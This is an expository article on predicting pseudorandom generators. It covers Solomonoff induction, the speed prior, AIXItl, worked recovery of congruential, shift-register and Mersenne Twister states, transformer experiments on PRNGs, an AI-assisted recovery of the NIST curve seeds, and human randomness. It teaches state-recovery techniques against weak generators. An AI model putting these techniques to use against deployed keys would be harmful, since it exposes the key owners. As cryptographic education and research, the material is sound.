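| Fastest | 2 × 10^14 | A fixed power of t |
| Minimum for any algorithm | 220,000 | No limit |

Generating 2 million bits takes at least 2 million steps, so t^10 is at least 10^63. Even if the assumption were true, this version of the method would be far too slow to use.

The revised paper also shows, without any unproved assumption, that a family of efficient predictors can do as well as any other efficient predictor. If some polynomial-time algorithm forecasts the next bits of a source accurately at nearly all positions, a member of the family does so too. Such forecasting is possible exactly when an efficient method can compress the source's output, block by block, to nearly its Shannon entropy. No efficient method comes close to doing this for a secure generator. Large constants in the running time may make these predictors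 impractical as well, but a bounded agent can in principle match every other bounded agent, even though it can't match M.

### The speed prior

An agent that uses more than polynomial time can have a guarantee closer to M's. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 is a computable mixture that gives less weight to slow programs as well as to long ones.

It works in phases. In phase i, a program of ℓ bits may run for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, and if it prints the observed data in that time, it adds 2^−i · 2^−ℓ to their probability. A program that needs T steps therefore first contributes in about phase ℓ + log₂ T, with a weight of about 2^−(2ℓ + log₂ T). By the dominance argument used for M, the total log loss on its output is at most about

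2ℓ + log₂ T bits.

Suppose a 2,000-bit program takes a billion steps to print a million bits. The speed prior's loss is then at most about 4,030 bits, so it makes at most about 4,030 errors, compared with a limit of 2,000 for M. The speed prior's limit also rises as the sequence gets longer, but very slowly, because doubling the running time adds only one bit.

The phases after phase i together add at most 2^−i to any probability, so a computer can stop once the remaining phases no longer matter. In this example, that happens around phase 4,040. Phase i can take up to about 2^i steps, so the calculation could need more than 10^1,200 steps. The number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the program, including the seed. If secure generators exist, any method with such an error limit needs computing time that grows faster than any polynomial.

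### Time-bounded AIXI

In the paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter described a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most ℓ bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. AIXItl runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

A program could win this contest by giving itself too high a rating. To prevent this, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length before its first action, and admits only programs proven never to rate themselves above the expected reward calculated from AIXI's mixture.

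AIXItl is at least as good, by AIXI's measure of expected reward, as every program within its length and time limits that has a short enough proof that it never overrates its own expected reward. This guarantee doesn't limit how many errors AIXItl makes, because a program with the right seed built in might predict a generator perfectly and still be excluded for lack of such a proof.

Each cycle takes about t · 2^ℓ steps. If ℓ is 2,000 and t is a billion, predicting each bit takes about 10^611 steps. The search for proofs takes additional time, which grows exponentially with the permitted length of a proof.

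### Treating a seed like a password

It may be possible to confine the exponential computation to finding the seed. A bounded version of Solomonoff's prior includes only programs that run within a time limit. Exact Bayesian inference with this prior is NP-hard, partly because it would have to distinguish a generator's output from coin tosses. That task is hard because of the seed, which is random and has no structure to learn, so a predictor has to guess it like a password.

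This suggests the conjecture that an efficient agent could keep its losses below a bound that grows moderately with the length of a program's structured part, such as the generator's code, and exponentially with the length of its structureless part, such as the seed. The exponential factor would be only 1,024 for a 10-bit seed but 2^128 for a 128-bit seed. A bound that large would guarantee nothing useful about predicting a secure generator, so it would not conflict with the generator's security.

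The conjecture still lacks an exact definition of "structured" for programs with a time limit. Its main support is the result that efficient induction is possible on average if one-way functions don't exist. This is weak evidence because the conjectured limit should hold for every source, not just on average.

### M as an ideal for real learners

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for induction. Nobody can run it, but people can design methods that come closer to it as computers improve. Philosophers defend ideals of rationality in a similar way, as standards that people can approach but never fully meet.

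Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal gives real learners any guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The claim that machine learning is approaching M would therefore be true whatever methods researchers used.

The advice to approximate the universal predictor M doesn't specify which M, since each universal machine gives a different one. The theory justifies them all equally, because each succeeds on every computable sequence. Putnam's argument shows that no computable approximation keeps this property, and the theory provides no way to tell which approximations work better in the short run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that two computable approximations may never come to agree, even with unlimited data. Sterkenburg concludes that little remains of the advice except to consider as many hypotheses as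 possible.

The time-limited results partly answer this objection. The speed prior is computable and has bounded error on every sequence that a program can generate quickly, so an approximation of M can keep some of M's guarantee. The bound still depends on the choice of machine, and the speed prior still requires too much computation to use in practice.

Secure generators reveal another weakness in the idea of approaching M gradually. An agent that has tried 2^40 of the possible 128-bit seeds has a chance of about 3 × 10^−27 of having found the right one. Doubling its computing power doubles this chance, but its best forecast stays almost exactly at one half. Nearly all the improvement in its forecasts would come at the end of the search, which no agent can complete.

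Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to study the assumptions built into actual learning methods. In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues chose the parameters of neural networks at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Simple functions were much more common than complicated ones, and they saw a similarity to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. In place of Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure of simplicity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. The two measures differ greatly on the output of a secure generator, which has a short description that an efficient compressor can't find.

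## Generators that bounded agents do predict

An agent with modest computing power can predict many generators in everyday use if it has the seed, if the seed has only a few possible values, or if the generator has a weak design.

An agent that has the seed can predict a generator's output by running the generator itself. Two people who encrypt their messages with a generator's bits rely on this, because sharing the seed lets both produce the same bits. Some generators also have a second secret that makes their output predictable. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) inserted a backdoor in a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who knew a secret number could work out the generator's state from about 32 bytes of output and predict everything after that.

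If the seed has few possible values, the agent can try them all. Programs often take their seed from the clock, and a clock that counts seconds has only 86,400 values in a day. However good the generator is, an agent that knows the date can eliminate candidates just as the Bayesian predictor does, with a total log loss of at most 16.4 bits and at most 16 errors. In 2006, a faulty edit to Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, left the process ID, which had at most 32,768 values, as the only part of the seed that varied. For about two years, attackers could list the keys that the library might produce.

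A weak design makes even a long seed useless, because the agent can calculate the generator's state from its output.

### Solving a congruential generator by hand

Suppose an agent knows that a generator follows the rule x → ax + c mod 101 and outputs its whole state, but doesn't know a or c. It sees 5, 48 and 46.

1. Each output is a times the previous one, plus c. Subtracting one output from the next removes c, so each difference is a times the difference before it, mod 101.
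2. The differences are 48 − 5 = 43 and 46 − 48 = −2. Therefore 43a and −2 leave the same remainder after division by 101.
3. Since 43 × 47 = 2,021, which is one more than 20 × 101, multiplying by 47 undoes multiplication by 43. This gives a = −2 × 47 = −94, which is the same as 7 mod 101.
4. The increment is c = 48 − 7 × 5 = 13.
5. The next output is 7 × 46 + 13 = 335, which leaves a remainder of 32.

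The agent did not have to try any of the 10,201 possible pairs of a and c. With a 128-bit prime modulus there would be about 2^256 pairs, but three outputs would still be enough. Euclid's algorithm would find the modular inverse (47 in the example) in fewer than 200 divisions.

If the agent doesn't know the modulus either, it needs a few more outputs. The next two after 32 are 35 and 56, so the differences between consecutive outputs are 43, −2, −14, 3 and 21. For any three consecutive differences, the first times the third, minus the square of the second, is a multiple of the modulus. The first three differences give 43 × (−14) − (−2)² = −606, and the next two sets of three give −202 and −303. The largest number that divides all three results is 101, which is the modulus.

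### From shift registers to ciphers

A shift register holds a row of bits. At each step it outputs the oldest bit and adds a new one, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of some of the bits in the row. The XOR is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones. Suppose an agent knows that a register holds three bits, but not which of them determine each new bit, and it sees the output 100101.

- After 100 came a 1, so the oldest bit counts.
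- After 001 came a 0, so the newest bit doesn't count.
- After 010 came a 1, so the middle bit counts.

The last three bits are 101, so the next bit is the XOR of 1 and 0, which is 1. In general, 2k bits of output are enough to predict a k-bit register. A 128-bit register has 2^128 possible states, but an agent can predict it after 256 bits by solving linear equations.

The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python, also updates its state with XORs. Its state has 19,937 bits, and its output repeats only after 2^19,937 − 1 steps, but this long period does not prevent prediction. Each output is a scrambled copy of one 32-bit piece of the state, and the scrambling is reversible, so an agent can recover the whole state from 624 consecutive outputs. An agent that sees only one bit of each output can still solve for the state after 19,937 bits.

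XOR equations don't work on congruential generators that hide part of their state, because multiplication carries digits from one position to the next. These generators include the toy generator, which shows only its top bit, and the drand48 family in the Unix standard C library. The drand48 family has a 48-bit state, and one of its functions, lrand48, returns the top 31 bits. An agent can try all 131,072 values of the 17 hidden bits and keep the one that gives the right next output. If a generator hides more bits, the agent can recover the state without trying every value by using lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points.

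Permuted congruential generators scramble the state before they output part of it. NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, uses one by default, with a 128-bit state and 64-bit outputs. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) describes a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the state from 64 outputs. The attack takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time and requires knowing the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling method.

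Nobody has published a practical attack on a generator that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with the full AES cipher and a random key. Researchers test a cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds of scrambling. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview sped up an existing attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of the full ten, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026). Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* calls the result a substantial advance that does not currently affect any system in use.

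The table lists the generators roughly in order of the computation that a predictor needs.

| Generator | Method that predicts it | Output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift register of k bits | XOR equations | 2k bits |
| Congruential, whole state visible | Differences and division | 3 numbers if the modulus is known |
| Mersenne Twister | Reversing the scrambling | 624 numbers |
| lrand48 | Trying 131,072 values | 2 numbers |
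| NumPy's permuted generator | Up to 20,000 processor hours | 64 numbers |
| Full AES with a random key | None known | – |

Standard statistical tests are a poor guide to this order. Tao and Barkeshli note that a congruential generator with 88 bits of state passes BigCrush, a demanding collection of such tests, and that permuted generators pass with 49 bits or fewer. Lattice reduction can predict the congruential generator, and an agent could search all the states of a permuted generator, since there are at most 2^49.

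### Transformers and congruential generators

In all these attacks, people found the weakness and wrote a program to exploit it. Researchers at the University of Maryland have studied whether transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can learn to predict generators from examples.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from congruential generators with many different multipliers, increments and seeds. They tested the transformers on sequences with the longest possible period, generated with multipliers and increments that did not appear in training. The weights stayed fixed during the test, so a transformer had to infer each new rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence.

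In the easier version of the task, all the sequences for a given network had the same modulus. For a modulus of 2,048, a single-layer network was enough. For moduli from 2^16 to 2^32, the researchers trained two-layer networks on about a million sequences of 512 numbers each. At 2^32, training took 22 hours on four graphics processors, and only one of five training runs produced a network that reached 100% accuracy and stayed there.

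The harder version used moduli that were also absent from training. A six-layer network with 76 million parameters, trained on 4.2 million sequences from 32,768 moduli, could predict sequences from new moduli up to about 2^16. In smaller experiments on this task, networks with fewer than three layers performed much worse.

### What the networks learned

When the modulus is a power of two, the low bits of a congruential generator's state repeat quickly. The toy generator's first eight states show the pattern.

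| State | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In binary | 0111 | 0110 | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 |

The last bit alternates between 1 and 0. The last two bits together repeat every four steps, the last three every eight, and only the top bit has the full period of sixteen.

Tao and colleagues found that their networks used this pattern. To predict the next number, a network relied most on the number 2^k places earlier, with k as large as the sequence so far allowed. It copied the lowest k bits from that number and computed the higher bits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore rose in steps, at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When the researchers cut off all the earlier numbers except the most influential one, the network still copied the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones.

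When the modulus was unfamiliar, the network first estimated it from the largest number it had seen so far. The researchers confirmed this by giving the network a sequence with modulus 2,048 and replacing one component's output with its output for modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

The networks learned these methods in stages. Early in training, they could predict only sequences short enough to repeat within their input, which they did by copying. Later, they quite suddenly became able to predict longer sequences and, at the same time, sequences from new generators.

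When the modulus is a known power of two, the algebraic method of differences solves every test sequence from three numbers. The networks needed many more, and how many they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so it about doubled each time the modulus became sixteen times larger.

### Permuted generators

In October 2025, Tao and Barkeshli extended the experiments to permuted generators like NumPy's, but with far smaller states. One has a 16-bit state and produces 8-bit outputs. If its state is 1010110000110101, it computes the output as follows.

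1. It takes the XOR of the two halves, 10101100 and 00110101, which is 10011001.
2. The first three bits of the state, 101, stand for the number 5.
3. It rotates 10011001 to the right by five places, moving the last five bits to the front. The output is 11001100.

The researchers trained a four-layer network on several types of generator at once, including some that simply hide the low half of the state, using about a million sequences for each type. The tests again used new multipliers and increments. After 512 numbers, the network predicted the next 8-bit number correctly more than 90% of the time on every type, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. Networks that specialised in one type came close to 100% after only 128 numbers. These generators take 65,536 steps to repeat, so the networks were not copying an earlier cycle.

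Another experiment resembled the prediction game. The generator had a 16-bit state and output only the top bit, like a larger version of the toy generator. The network was not given the multiplier or increment, but it predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time.

A network trained on the rotating generator grouped 8-bit numbers that are rotations of one another, such as 00001111 and 11110000. This grouping is useful because the generator rotates its output by a varying amount. In the network trained on all the generator types, the middle layers had separated the types by the 128th number, without labels identifying them.

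Tao and Barkeshli point out that this goes beyond published attacks on permuted generators, which require the multiplier and modulus. However, the network's task was easier because the generator was very small. By their estimate, trying every multiplier, increment and seed of the 16-bit generator takes about 4 trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in less than an hour.

### The gap between these experiments and secure generators

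Larger generators are much harder for the networks to predict. In experiments with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22, the number of outputs a network had to see before its accuracy exceeded 90% was about half the square root of the modulus, so that number doubled with every two extra bits of state.

| Bits of state | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 128 |
| 22 | 1,024 |
| 128, if the trend continued | 9 × 10^18 |

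NumPy's generator has 128 bits of state. If the trend held at that size, a network would need so many outputs that producing them at a billion a second would take almost 300 years, whereas the 2020 attack needs only 64 outputs. The trend was measured on small generators and may not continue that far, but in those measurements the number of outputs needed grows exponentially with the length of the state. The fourth-root trend for simple congruential generators is also exponential in the length of the state, even though algebra can predict those generators in polynomial time. A network's failure to predict a generator is therefore only weak evidence that the generator is secure.

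Training also becomes harder as the state grows. With 20 bits of state, a network that started from random weights predicted the 640th number correctly only 4% of the time. To reach 97%, the researchers started from a network that had already learned an 18-bit version and mixed a few 18-bit sequences into the early training. With 22 bits, a similar procedure reached 93%. This method works because generators of different sizes share patterns that a network can learn.

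The networks succeeded by using patterns such as low bits that repeat early. By definition, a secure generator has no pattern that would noticeably help an efficient network predict it. Tao and Barkeshli leave the study of transformers on cryptographically secure generators to future work.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, Anthropic solved an old puzzle that involved a weak generator and a small number of possible seeds. The puzzle concerned elliptic curves, which many websites use for digital signatures. Cook gives the form of the curves as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. The US standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000. Each curve's value of b came from a 160-bit string, also called a seed, which the NSA supplied without explanation.

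The standard derived b from the seed with a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose a seed to get a particular b. But the NSA could have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG made the suspicion that it had done so more credible.

*A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that two NSA engineers generated the seeds and that nobody could later remember exactly how. One of them, Jerry Solinas, recalled hashing a joke message. It was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to the account quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer. His post *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* described the task as a password-cracking challenge, since the seeds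 were thought to be hashes of English sentences.

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarises how Anthropic's AI model Claude found that the seeds had a different origin. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used a random number generator from a 1990s C library. It noticed that every 32-bit block began with a 0 in some seeds for a less common family of curves. This would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases, but it always happens with lrand48, whose outputs have 31 bits.

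The seeds of the main curves contained only 8 bits from each step of the generator, so Claude used lattice reduction to recover the full 48-bit state. It then ran the generator backwards, which is as easy as running it forwards because an agent can undo each multiplication, as in the example with 43 and 47. The starting states were clock times, in seconds since 1970.

Valsorda confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the program. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program cut the output into 20-byte strings and tested each one as a seed. The 1,842nd string is the published seed.

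A 160-bit string has about 10^48 possible values, but there were only about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. An agent that suspected this generator and a clock seed could have found the starting time by trying every second of those two years, without lattice reduction. Producing the first 8,000 strings for each second takes about 10^13 steps, or about three hours at a billion steps a second. Even if the program could have started from any 32-bit number, the chance that one of the first 8,000 strings from some start would match the P-256 seed by coincidence is about 2 in 10^35.

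No one has explained why the program skipped some strings that would have given suitable curves, including the 876th in the run for P-256. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had freely chosen the time and any of the first sixteen suitable strings, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most specific proposal for how the NSA could have hidden a weakness required 70 bits. He concludes that the discovery rules out that method and leaves too little freedom for a deliberate backdoor.

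The weak generator did no harm here, because the curves and their seeds are public. If it had been used to make a private key, anyone who knew roughly when the program ran could recreate the key. Some cryptographic software still uses weak generators. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* warns that a JavaScript library for digital signatures can fall back on Math.random, a fast generator not designed to be secure. An attacker who exploits this can obtain the private key and forge signatures for as long as the key remains in use.

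## People as predictors and as sources of random choices

People are bounded agents too, and they usually judge a sequence by looking at it rather than by calculating. Most people think the coin tosses HTHTTHTT are more likely than HHHHHHHH, although a fair coin produces each with probability 1/256. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues argue in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* that this answer makes sense if people are instead judging whether a coin or some regular process produced the sequence.

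### A score for seeming random

Griffiths and colleagues measure how random a sequence x seems by

randomness(x) = log₂ [P(x | random) / P(x | regular)].

P(x | random) is the probability that fair coin tosses produce x, which is 2^−ℓ for ℓ tosses. P(x | regular) is the probability of x under the regular processes a person considers. A positive score is evidence for chance, and a negative one for a regular process.

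Suppose someone expects a regular process to produce one of four patterns half the time: all heads, all tails, or either of the two alternating sequences. The other half of the time, all sequences of eight flips are equally likely. HHHHHHHH is then about 32 times as likely to come from a regular process as from a coin, so its score is about −5. HTHTTHTT is twice as likely to come from a coin, so its score is +1.

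The score depends on which regular processes the person considers. If they include every computable process, weighted as in the universal mixture M, the score is roughly K − ℓ. A million bits from a 2,000-bit program then score about −998,000, overwhelming evidence against chance. People notice far fewer patterns. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but Griffiths and colleagues presume that nobody looking at these digits would call them simple or non-random.

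### The patterns people notice

To model people, Griffiths and colleagues replace the universal machine with simpler machines called automata. The most basic one repeats a short motif, such as H or HT. At each step it either continues the motif, with a fixed probability, or switches to another, favoring shorter ones. The others also have a memory, and how they read it determines which sequences they can produce.

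| Automaton | Memory | Patterns it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | Only its current state | Repeated motifs | HTHTHTHT |
| Pushdown | Last item in is first out | Mirror images, with or without swapping H and T | HHHTTHHH |
| Queue | First item in is first out | Exact copies | HHHTHHHT |
| Stack | Can read any stored item | Both mirror images and copies | Either of the last two |

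An older measure by Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold is a special case of the finite-state model. It gives a sequence one point for each run of identical tosses and two for each alternating stretch. HHTTHTHTH has two runs and one alternating stretch, so it scores 4. In their 1997 experiment, 97 people rated ten sequences of 21 tosses. The sequences that seemed most random switched between heads and tails about 14 times, although a fair coin averages 10 switches. The scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings, and adjusting the finite-state model's two parameters raised the correlation to 0.99.

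In a harder test, Griffiths and colleagues had 40 students classify 128 sequences of eight tosses as random or not. Half the students saw each sequence all at once, and the stack automaton fitted their answers best, with a correlation of 0.83. The others saw one toss at a time, and the queue automaton fitted their answers best, with a correlation of 0.75. On sequences left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.79 for the stack automaton and 0.73 for the queue automaton. Students who saw one toss at a time noticed copies but not mirror images, which suggests that their working memory returned items in the order they arrived.

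In another experiment, 23 students saw sequences of coin tosses with one toss hidden. They knew that the process was not random and had to guess the missing toss. Each guess became part of a sequence they saw later, so over 640 trials the sequences drifted towards the ones they considered regular. The all-tails sequence made up 8.5% of the results, all heads 6.8% and HHTTTTHT 0.01%. The stack automaton's probabilities had a correlation of up to 0.92 with these frequencies.

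Griffiths and colleagues also tried a model that is closer to M and uses every Turing machine with five internal states. Its correlations with the students' classifications were only 0.38 and 0.45, partly because it rated symmetrical sequences as more random than the students did. The automata have more adjustable parameters, which somewhat favours them in this comparison, but they still did better after a penalty for the extra parameters.

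Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness* that a learner with fewer hypotheses can recognise a pattern from less data. People may become suspicious after very few observations. When the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009, a commission investigated even though officials insisted that manipulation was impossible (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, 2018).

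### Why a weak generator looks random

The toy generator's first eight bits are 00011101. The second half (1101) is not a copy of the first half (0001), its mirror image (1000), or its mirror image with the digits swapped (0111). With the four patterns in the earlier example, these bits score +1, the same as HTHTTHTT.

The next eight bits, 11100010, are the first eight with every 0 and 1 swapped. Anyone who knew this rule could predict every bit after the eighth without arithmetic. But the automata above cannot produce a swapped copy in the original order, so their scores don't reflect this pattern.

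Larger generators of this type have the same weakness, but each half is much longer. In the top bit of the 48-bit drand48 family, the swapped copy begins after 2^47 steps. Someone who read one bit a second would reach it after about 4.5 million years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum expect that people could very rarely tell a congruential generator's bits from coin tosses, even though the program that produces them is very short. The pattern is hard to notice by eye, but a person who suspects such a generator and sees its full state can still solve for its rule with pencil and paper, as in the previous section's example.

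People's ideas about randomness can make their forecasts worse than a constant forecast. According to Griffiths and colleagues, sequences look most random to people when 60% to 70% of the bits differ from the one before. Someone who gave a switch that probability at every step would still guess about half of a secure generator's bits correctly, but would lose an average of 1.03 to 1.13 bits per forecast. Always giving each outcome a probability of one half would lose 1 bit per forecast.

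### Sequences that people make up

The same ideas affect the sequences people produce when they try to be random. They switch between heads and tails too often and keep the two counts too nearly equal. When choosing digits, they avoid repeating the last one.

One explanation for the flaws in people's random choices is that they suppress their habits imperfectly. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that the mind generates possibilities by a general method that moves from each one to others nearby. In two experiments, people showed the same departures from randomness when they drew from uneven distributions or from ones they had only just learned.

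In very short sequences, people's departures from randomness are small. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, collected 21,975 made-up strings of eight coin flips. They told participants that they would be paid only if a program could not confidently identify their strings as human. The researchers then predicted the eighth flip from the first seven, using a table of how often heads followed each of the 128 possible beginnings. The average squared error was 0.2441, compared with 0.25 for always answering one half, so the table could guess the eighth flip correctly at most about 58% of the time. The table treated all participants alike, so it could not use anyone's personal habits.

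*A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* argues that people's sequences look much closer to random when compared over short windows. In four tosses of a fair coin, HH and HT each occur 0.75 times on average. But HT appears at least once in 11 of the 16 possible sequences, and HH in only 8, because three heads in a row contain HH twice. Someone who sees only short stretches therefore has some reason to think HH is rarer. This may explain the bias against repeats, but a program that records enough of a person's choices can still exploit it.

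### Programs that predict people

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine from electrical relays to play matching pennies against people. In this game, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. The machine could gain an advantage only if people's choices had a pattern. Hagelbarger's paper *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* presents the machine as a step towards computers that adjust to their surroundings, which might help telephone companies serve customers whose needs change.

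Claude Shannon built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memo, which LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes. The machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. When it found a pattern in what the player did in one of these situations, it stored the pattern and predicted that the player would follow it again.

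A modern program by Ilya Perederiy uses 64 counters to predict a person's key presses. FlowingData's *a game to test your ability to pick random numbers* (2019) explains that, for each of the 32 possible combinations of five presses, the program counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. It then predicts whichever has been more common after the latest five. Hackaday's *how random is random* (2019) reports that the player loses $1 when the program guesses correctly and gains $1.05 when it guesses wrong. Random presses would earn the player an average of $25 in 1,000 rounds. If the program were right 64% of the time, the player would lose about $262 over the same number of rounds.

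Scott Aaronson wrote a similar program for a class at Berkeley, in which students typed "f" or "d" as randomly as they could. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson recalls that the program predicted 70% to 80% of the key presses and that he could not beat it himself. One student, who claimed to have "just used his free will", held it to exactly 50%.

In a later and more careful study, *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) found a lower average. They asked 34 volunteers to type 1,000 bits each and collected over a hundred more sequences from people playing against a program. They trained predictors on 100 to 150 consecutive bits and tested them on the next five. The best were right about 64% of the time. Small neural networks, a standard statistical method and simulated quantum circuits with eight parameters did about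 equally well. The last three or four bits were enough, and predictors that used more did worse. A few volunteers typed bits that no method could predict. Playing against a program and seeing the running score made little difference to how random people's choices were.

With more options, people's personal habits become easier to see. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, had 20 students each say two series of 300 random digits from 1 to 9, at one digit a second. Their program scored every short pattern by how often it or a similar one occurred in one series, and used these scores to predict that student's other series. Given two series by one student and a third by another, the program could identify the third up to 88% of the time.

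| Source of the choices | Correct predictions | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's students, two keys | 70–80%, with one student at 50% | 50% |
| Bocharov and colleagues' volunteers, bits | About 64% | 50% |
| Schulz and colleagues' students, digits | 27% on average, 46% for the most predictable | 11% |
| Pseudorandom input to Perederiy's program | 50% | 50% |

The habits depend on the task. Math Tourist (2009) reports an experiment in which 119 people played 50 games of rock-paper-scissors against a computer, and 55.5% of them opened with rock. Players also tended to repeat their choices, unlike people imitating coin tosses. After choosing paper, they chose it again 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random play.

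People can learn to choose more randomly. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, gave students feedback on five or ten statistics of the sequences they typed. At first, every student's sequences differed significantly from random ones. With practice, the students produced sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on these statistics. This is a much weaker standard than the security of a pseudorandom generator, which has to hold against every efficient test.

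### A person and a short program

Perederiy's program can predict a typical person who is trying to be random, and a congruential generator produces bits in which a person sees no pattern. Both programs are only a few lines long. The predictor works because it keeps exact counts over hundreds of key presses, which few people could do in their heads. The generator's output looks random because its regularities are not the kinds that people notice.

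Perederiy's program could learn to predict the toy generator. Every five-bit stretch occurs only once in the sixteen-bit loop, so the program's counters would predict every bit correctly from the 22nd onwards. A generator with a 48-bit state takes far too long to repeat for this to work. Hackaday reports that in 100,000 trials of 200 pseudorandom inputs each, the program averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Real coin tosses would give the same average and standard deviation.

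The generator would be easier for the universal predictor M to predict than the person, because M's errors on the generator would eventually stop. The best programs for predicting people get about a third of the key presses wrong. A forecast that always gives its predicted key a 64% probability, and is right 64% of the time, loses at least 0.94 bits per press. M might detect patterns that these programs miss, but if people's choices depend partly on fresh physical noise in the brain, even M would keep making errors for as long as they typed.

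## Agents that choose their actions with a pseudorandom generator

Programs such as Perederiy's beat people at matching pennies because people's choices have patterns. A player can avoid this weakness by letting a pseudorandom generator choose. How well that works depends on the opponent's computing power and on whether the opponent can obtain the seed.

### Matching pennies with a generator

Suppose Ann wins $1 from Ben whenever their coins match, and Ben wins $1 from Ann whenever they differ. Ben chooses heads or tails with a pseudorandom generator, and Ann tries to predict his choices. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, her average gain per round is (1/2 + ε) − (1/2 − ε) = 2ε dollars.

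If the generator is secure and Ann is limited to polynomial time, ε is negligible. With ε at most one in a billion, Ben's expected loss over a million rounds is at most a fifth of a cent. If Ann could use the universal predictor M, she would make at most about 2,000 errors on the output of a 2,000-bit program. She would gain at least about $996,000 in a million rounds, and from some point on she would win every round.

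Ann does even better if she has unlimited computing power and also knows the generator's code. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) prove in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if Ben has only r random bits for n rounds, Ann can gain at least n − r dollars on average. With a 256-bit seed and a million rounds, she can gain at least $999,744 on average.

In the proof, Ann eliminates seeds and guesses with the majority, as the Bayesian predictor does. If a share p of the remaining seeds produce the bit she guesses, her expected gain in the round is 2p − 1 dollars. Seeing Ben's choice also gives her an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the seed. For every p from one half to one, these two numbers add up to at least 1. She can learn at most r bits in total, so her expected gain over n rounds is at least n − r dollars.

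With the toy generator and a random seed, Ann is right 50% of the time in the first round, 62.5% in the second and third, 75% in the fourth and fifth, and 100% from the sixth round on. Over sixteen rounds she gains $12.50 on average, slightly more than the guaranteed $12.

Ben is safe because he chooses with a generator, but this also means he can't exploit patterns in Ann's choices. If her choices were 64% predictable, a player who exploited them would gain an average of 28 cents a round, while Ben would only break even.

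### Equilibrium with few random bits

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fresh fair coin every round. If both have unlimited computation but can toss fewer than n coins each over n rounds, there is no equilibrium. Whatever strategies they use, each could make a positive gain by switching to one that predicts the other. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be gaining already, and at least one would want to switch.

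If two polynomial-time players each choose their actions with their own secure generator, they are in an approximate equilibrium, since neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies. Budinich and Fortnow show that such equilibria, with seeds much shorter than the game, exist if and only if one-way functions do. Without one-way functions, each player could efficiently predict the other's choices. At least one player would not already be making a profit, and that player would do better by predicting the other.

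A seed can be shorter still if the opponent's running time has a fixed limit. Trying every 60-bit seed takes about 10^18 trials. In a game of a million rounds, that is the cube of the number of rounds, which is too many for an opponent whose running time is limited to the square. Budinich and Fortnow prove that a seed whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds can be enough, if its owner may use more time than the opponent. Their proof requires a further unproved assumption about hard problems.

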